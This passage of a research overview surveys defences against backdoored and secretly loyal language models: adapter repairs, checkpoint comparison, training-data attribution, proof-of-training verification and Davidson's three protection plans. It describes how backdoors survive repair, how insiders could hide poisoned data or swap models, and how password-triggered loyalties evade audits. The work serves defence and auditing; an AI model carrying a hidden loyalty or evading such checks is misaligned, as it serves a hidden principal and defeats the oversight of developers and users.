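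The method was much better than clean fine-tuning, but the refusal backdoor still worked about a quarter of the time in the larger model. The 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its general ability after the repair, averaging 63.5% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 66.3% for a clean model and 62.8% for the backdoored one. On grade-school maths problems, the clean model scored 23.0%, the backdoored model 13.6% and the repaired one 17.6%, so the repair recovered less than half of the lost ability.

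Other methods use an artificial backdoor more directly. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor can make it ignore others too. It proposes that developers plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this also removes any unknown ones. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, which relies on the same effect, found that backdoors for the same task caused similar changes inside the model, so the effect may not extend to backdoors for other tasks.

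*Lethe* (2025) dilutes the backdoor instead. The defender trains a clean model on a dataset less than a tenth the size of the original training set, then merges its weights with the suspect model's.

### The methods in the November 2026 press reports

In a November 2026 article, Antipov describes three ways to disable hidden commands and says that in some tests they lowered attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. One is Li and Kim's method, described above. Another adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests on four families of models, this reduced attack success from 100% to 10% or less. But it has to be used while the model is learning the backdoor, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

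The third method cleans LoRA adapters, the small add-ons that people share to customise a model. It finds the directions in which a backdoor acts and removes them without retraining. Fu and Gao (2026), who credit this method to Li and Kim as well, tested it and several related ones in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*.

An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding a multiple of BA, the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest version of the defence, the defender adds a phrase to some ordinary prompts, records how the adapter's output changes, and finds the unit vector u along which it changes most. The defender then replaces B with

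B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

where I is the identity matrix. The adapter can no longer push the model's activations in direction u.

The defence also worked when the phrase was a polite ending such as "thank you" rather than the trigger. This is because a small adapter can act in only a few directions, and the strongest one tends to dominate its response to any change in the prompt. In Fu and Gao's tests, the defence cut attack success from 60.4% to zero in less than five seconds. It failed on one model in which the backdoor was spread more evenly over several directions.

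Fine-tuning the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples brought attack success back to between 91.7% and 100% after one pass for most of the single-round methods, and to 100% after two passes for all of them. Two passes were also enough to put the backdoor in a clean model, so the second result is little evidence that the backdoor had survived the repair. The loss on the poisoned examples during the first pass is better evidence. It was 0.399 for a repaired adapter and 2.270 for a new one. The repaired adapter learned the behaviour much more easily, which means that much of the backdoor must have remained in its weights.

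Fu and Gao also built a stronger version that removes six directions from both matrices and, in its full form, adds directions from a harmless adapter. With this version, attack success was close to zero after the first pass and about 43% after the second. They tested it only on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Like the other adapter methods, it requires a base model that the defender trusts.

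### What a repair does to a clean model

Repairing a model after a false alarm may damage it without any benefit. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured this damage by applying eight standard defences both to poisoned image classifiers and to nearly identical ones with no working backdoor. In the main comparison, seven of the defences lowered the accuracy of the classifiers without a working backdoor by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points.

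The eighth, anti-backdoor learning, ruined most of the clean classifiers. The paper that introduced it reported a loss of only 0.7 points on clean CIFAR-10 data, so its safety seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Neural Cleanse did no harm when its detector found nothing, but forcing it to repair a clean classifier lowered accuracy by 3.40 points. Repair by removing neurons and then fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

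Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations, and found that multiple-choice tests could miss the resulting damage to the models' written answers. A developer who checks only multiple-choice scores might release a repaired model that no longer writes properly.

### Why a successful test does not clear an unknown backdoor

Researchers can measure how well a repair removed a backdoor because they know the trigger and can compare the attack's success rate with it before and after the repair. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison, since the success rate on ordinary prompts is close to zero both before and after. Even a developer who has removed a backdoor that an audit found can't tell whether the model has another.

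A good record on test models helps only if the unknown backdoor resembles the ones tested. If a method has removed all of 30 test backdoors, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence, for backdoors drawn from the same source. An attacker doesn't have to draw from that source. The tests also overlap across papers. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which looks for unusual shifts in the directions a model uses to refuse requests, studied the same five attacks as Li and Kim. A method could do well in both settings by exploiting something those five attacks have in common.

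Harabor and colleagues show how much a defence can depend on knowing a backdoor's trigger. Steering suppressed backdoors better when they computed the steering direction from the trigger itself than when they used general questions about dangerous behaviour, like those in Anthropic's probes. Without the trigger, steering worked no better than pushing the activations in random directions.

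## Using training records in an audit

Training records are the stored data, code, checkpoints and logs that show how a model was made. A developer who has kept the training data can search it, as well as the finished model, for an unknown trigger. *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining prevention and auditing, and training records allow this because an auditor can use the material that a filter examined before training to decide where to look. In Anthropic's blind test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only team that failed was the one without the training data.

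### Searching the data and testing the model

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its training records to explain a harmless quirk. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. When a later model used it even more, staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They then compared stored outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs that mentioned these creatures. Staff also searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many more mentions of goblins, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

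The original cause was a reward, so a filter for bad documents would have missed it. OpenAI could find the cause because it had kept the model's outputs. But the search started from a word that people had already noticed, and GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause.

Auditors can also find a suspicion to test in the training data. Someone who read the poisoned transcripts that the monitor flagged in Lamerton and Roger's study would probably have learned whom the model served and when, the two facts that Petri needed to bring out the loyalty. An auditor could then test that suspicion in about 20 runs instead of searching through 200,000 runs. The researchers tested the monitor and the audits separately, and nobody has yet measured how well the two work together.

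Reading training samples reveals a problem only if some of them look wrong. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for patterns across a whole preference dataset, which pairs a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ significantly between the preferred and rejected answers, and hypothesise that training will strengthen or suppress those features.

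Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Dolci, the open preference dataset for the OLMo 3 models. They traced a known increase in compliance with harmful requests to pairs in which the preferred answer complied. They also found that training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to test for. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, describes the results in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior*.

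This is useful for generating suspicions that no auditor would have thought of. It works less well for rare poison, because a few hundred poisoned pairs among hundreds of thousands may not produce a significant difference.

### Comparing checkpoints

With saved checkpoints, an auditor can also study what a stage of training taught without reading its data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an original model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 pieces of web text. They recorded the activations at the first five tokens, in a layer halfway through the network. For each position j, they computed

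δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before)]

The texts were unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning, but δ still pointed towards that subject. To interpret δ, the researchers converted it into related words. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. When they did this with a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke with a method for baking cakes.

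An AI agent with these clues and five questions identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified specific details for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, which a filter that reads documents would pass. The agent with the clues identified cats as the subject without asking any questions.

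Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent, on average, identified more than the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a model learns a behaviour strongly affects how easy the behaviour is to identify. The researchers trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked it into the normal preference-training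 stage, and 16.3% when a model had learned it from another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. It made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

The best results in that study generally required a reference model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues warn that many real models have no natural reference, but a developer who saves a checkpoint before each stage has one. Diluted poison is a harder problem. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through pretraining, saving checkpoints more often will not help much, because each stretch of training contains the same tiny share of poison. Comparing checkpoints is better suited to a purchased fine-tuning dataset that someone has filled with examples of one behaviour.

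### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

Once an audit has found a behaviour, the developer can try to trace it to the data that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri did this in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) for a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the request included an instruction about style or format, such as a limit of 50 words.

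Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards.
2. Run both answers to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint, and subtract the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer. The average of these differences is a vector b, which represents the change in behaviour.
3. For each pair i in the training data, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred answer to get a vector dᵢ.
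4. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity, (b · dᵢ) / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖), which is highest when the two vectors point the same way.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training, which reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss of mathematical ability. Twenty AI models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out answers from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. Recording where each example came from can therefore be at least as useful as scoring its content.

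Once the vector b was ready, ranking the whole dataset took about 12 processor-hours, or $30. A gradient-based method cost $320 and a judge model $500. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that such simple methods can compete with more elaborate ones while running 20 times faster. The retraining costs more than the ranking, but any ranking has a top 30,000, so the ranking proves little without it.

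In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts at each task are the training data, so the developer has to store them and their scores. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes a test in which a nonsense word made a small model give a nonsense reply. Removing the attempts that had earned extra reward and retraining weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other attempts at random had no effect. The researchers already knew which attempts to remove, so the result shows that the behaviour had a traceable cause, but not that an auditor could have found that cause.

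Tracing a behaviour to its training data works best when a limited set of examples caused it. In Phantom Transfer, every example contributed a little, so an auditor would have a better chance of tracing the behaviour to a data supplier than to particular examples.

### Checking that the records are true

An insider who trains a model on extra data can leave that data out of the log, so an outside auditor needs a way to check that the recorded data produced the model.

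In earlier schemes, known as proof of learning, the developer hands over the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The verifier then retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. Seddik and colleagues object that this method takes too much computation for large language models, finds problems only after training, and can miss the small changes to the weights that a backdoor needs.

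Their alternative, proof of training steps (PoTS), dates from October 2025 and checks individual steps while training is under way:

1. The developer and the verifier start with the same checkpoint.
2. The developer trains the model on one batch of data, then gives the verifier the new weights and the recipe. The recipe includes the batch in its exact order, the architecture, the training settings, the random seeds and, where relevant, the software and hardware.
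3. The verifier repeats the step with the declared batch but updates only the last layers, beginning with the one that turns activations into a score for each possible token.
4. The verifier compares the two versions of those layers and accepts the step only if

   ‖W(verifier) − W(developer)‖ < ε

The threshold ε comes from repeated honest runs, which differ slightly. A developer could also give the verifier a hash of each batch before training on it. A hash is a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change, so the verifier would notice if anyone later rewrote the log.

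Updating only the last layers is enough for a single step because their update depends on the weights at the start of the step, which the developer and verifier both have. By the second step, the developer's earlier layers have changed but the verifier's have not, so the results drift apart even if the developer is honest. Detection got worse as Seddik and colleagues increased the number of steps between checks from one to four.

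PoTS was tested on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, in a scenario where the developer declared clean data but trained on poisoned data. Checking the last layer alone gave a clear signal in most models when about 10% of a batch was poisoned. Llama 3.2 1B needed 50%, but checking a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. PoTS also detected every attempt to hide up to three extra poisoned steps. In the best case, checking a training step took about a third as long as running it.

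At that rate, checking every step would add about $12,000 to the $35,000 training run in the earlier example. Checking a random 1% of steps would cost about $120. If an insider slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 different steps, that sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of those steps. But the check might still miss the undeclared document, because one document in a batch of 1,000 is 0.1% of the batch, a hundredth of the smallest share tested.

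PoTS has other limitations. Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, and the verifier needs the same hardware as the developer. PoTS is also poorly suited to LoRA, which does not adjust the layers that the verifier checks.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared data produced the weights. If the developer did not recognise the "blue heron" posts as poison, the posts would be in the declared batches and every training step would pass verification. The same is true of number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls. The proof is still useful because it forces an attacker to leave the poison in the records, where a better filter or a later audit may find it. The auditor could also compare the trusted final checkpoint with the released file to detect edits made to the weights after training.

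### Davidson's three cases

In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson distinguishes three levels of protection that a company might have.

| Case | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
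| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspects that leading AI companies are currently at Plan C. An insider at such a company doesn't need to poison any data, because it is probably easier to replace the deployed model with a secretly loyal one that nobody has audited.

Plan B prevents the swap, but Davidson expects that it will eventually be insufficient. An attacker can still train the model on data that appears in no record, so the auditor has nothing to search. The trigger can be any password, and Davidson thinks password-triggered loyalties are very hard for audits to catch. Models may also get better at keeping secrets. The danger becomes much greater once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors.

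Davidson therefore sees Plan B as a temporary measure while companies build the tracking that Plan A requires. The research note still suggests devoting about 55% of research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C, since companies will most likely rely on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. One idea for strengthening Plan B is to train several known passwords into the model, along with a master password that overrides them. The developer would include the master password whenever the model is used, in the hope that it also overrides an attacker's password.

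In January 2026, Davidson thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. The results Lamerton and Roger published in May make Plan B look weaker even for current models. But the loyalty they studied appeared only in unusual conversations, so Davidson may still be right about a loyalty that is always active.

### Disagreement about how hard the problem is

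Kwon and colleagues, including Davidson, are cautious about how much Plan A's data tracking can achieve (*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, 2026). In their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, they warn that inspecting the content of training data is not enough because of subliminal learning and inductive backdoors.

Their agenda has five parts. Researchers would build test models with broader loyalties, try existing defences on them, find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, protect monitoring systems from tampering, and develop ways to detect and remove loyalties after training. To detect loyalties, they suggest checking whether a model's activations give one person or organisation a special role in its decisions, compared with similar names. They acknowledge that such a role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about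 that person or organisation.

A reader replied that such research could help attackers as well as defenders. One of the researchers agreed and suggested publishing studies of the test models without explaining how to make them. This would keep the instructions from attackers, but it would also make the results harder for other researchers to check.

Dave Banerjee, another co-author, is more hopeful in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Banerjee expects attackers to have an AI research agent do the work, so someone has to instruct the agent. Companies could look for such instructions in their employees' chat logs. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they could check one another's work. Once a company has traced a loyalty to an employee, it can lock that person out and retrain the model.

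These advantages depend on good records and security, and Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies have them. Cross-checking would also be much less useful if one company pulled far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

Kwon and colleagues define a secret loyalty by what a model's outputs and actions do for a particular principal, so an auditor can test for one without deciding whether the model is loyal in a human sense. This definition avoids most of the difficulty raised by another reader, who questioned whether "loyalty" means anything for a language model, since it lacks a person's continuity over time.

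### What developers and the law require

Ai2 publishes the preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its OLMo models, so Goodfire's researchers could trace faults to individual examples. OpenAI was able to search its stored outputs and fine-tuning data for goblins, but its account mentions no safeguard to stop an insider from altering them. Neither example amounts to Plan A. Kwon and colleagues recommend that developers treat the integrity of training as a security problem, restrict access even for executives, and include tests for loyalty to particular principals in their internal audits.

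The state laws passed so far focus on other duties. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will require the same from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Incident reports won't reveal a hidden behaviour that nobody has noticed.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors only check that a developer followed its own safety framework, the audits will cover hidden behaviours only where the framework commits the developer to looking for them. An annual audit could also miss a behaviour introduced by an update a month later.

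Auditors would need a model's weights and training records to search for a backdoor with the methods that have worked best. A developer can grant access to the weights at any time, but if it starts tracking its training data only in 2028, it will have no reliable records for the models it trained before then.
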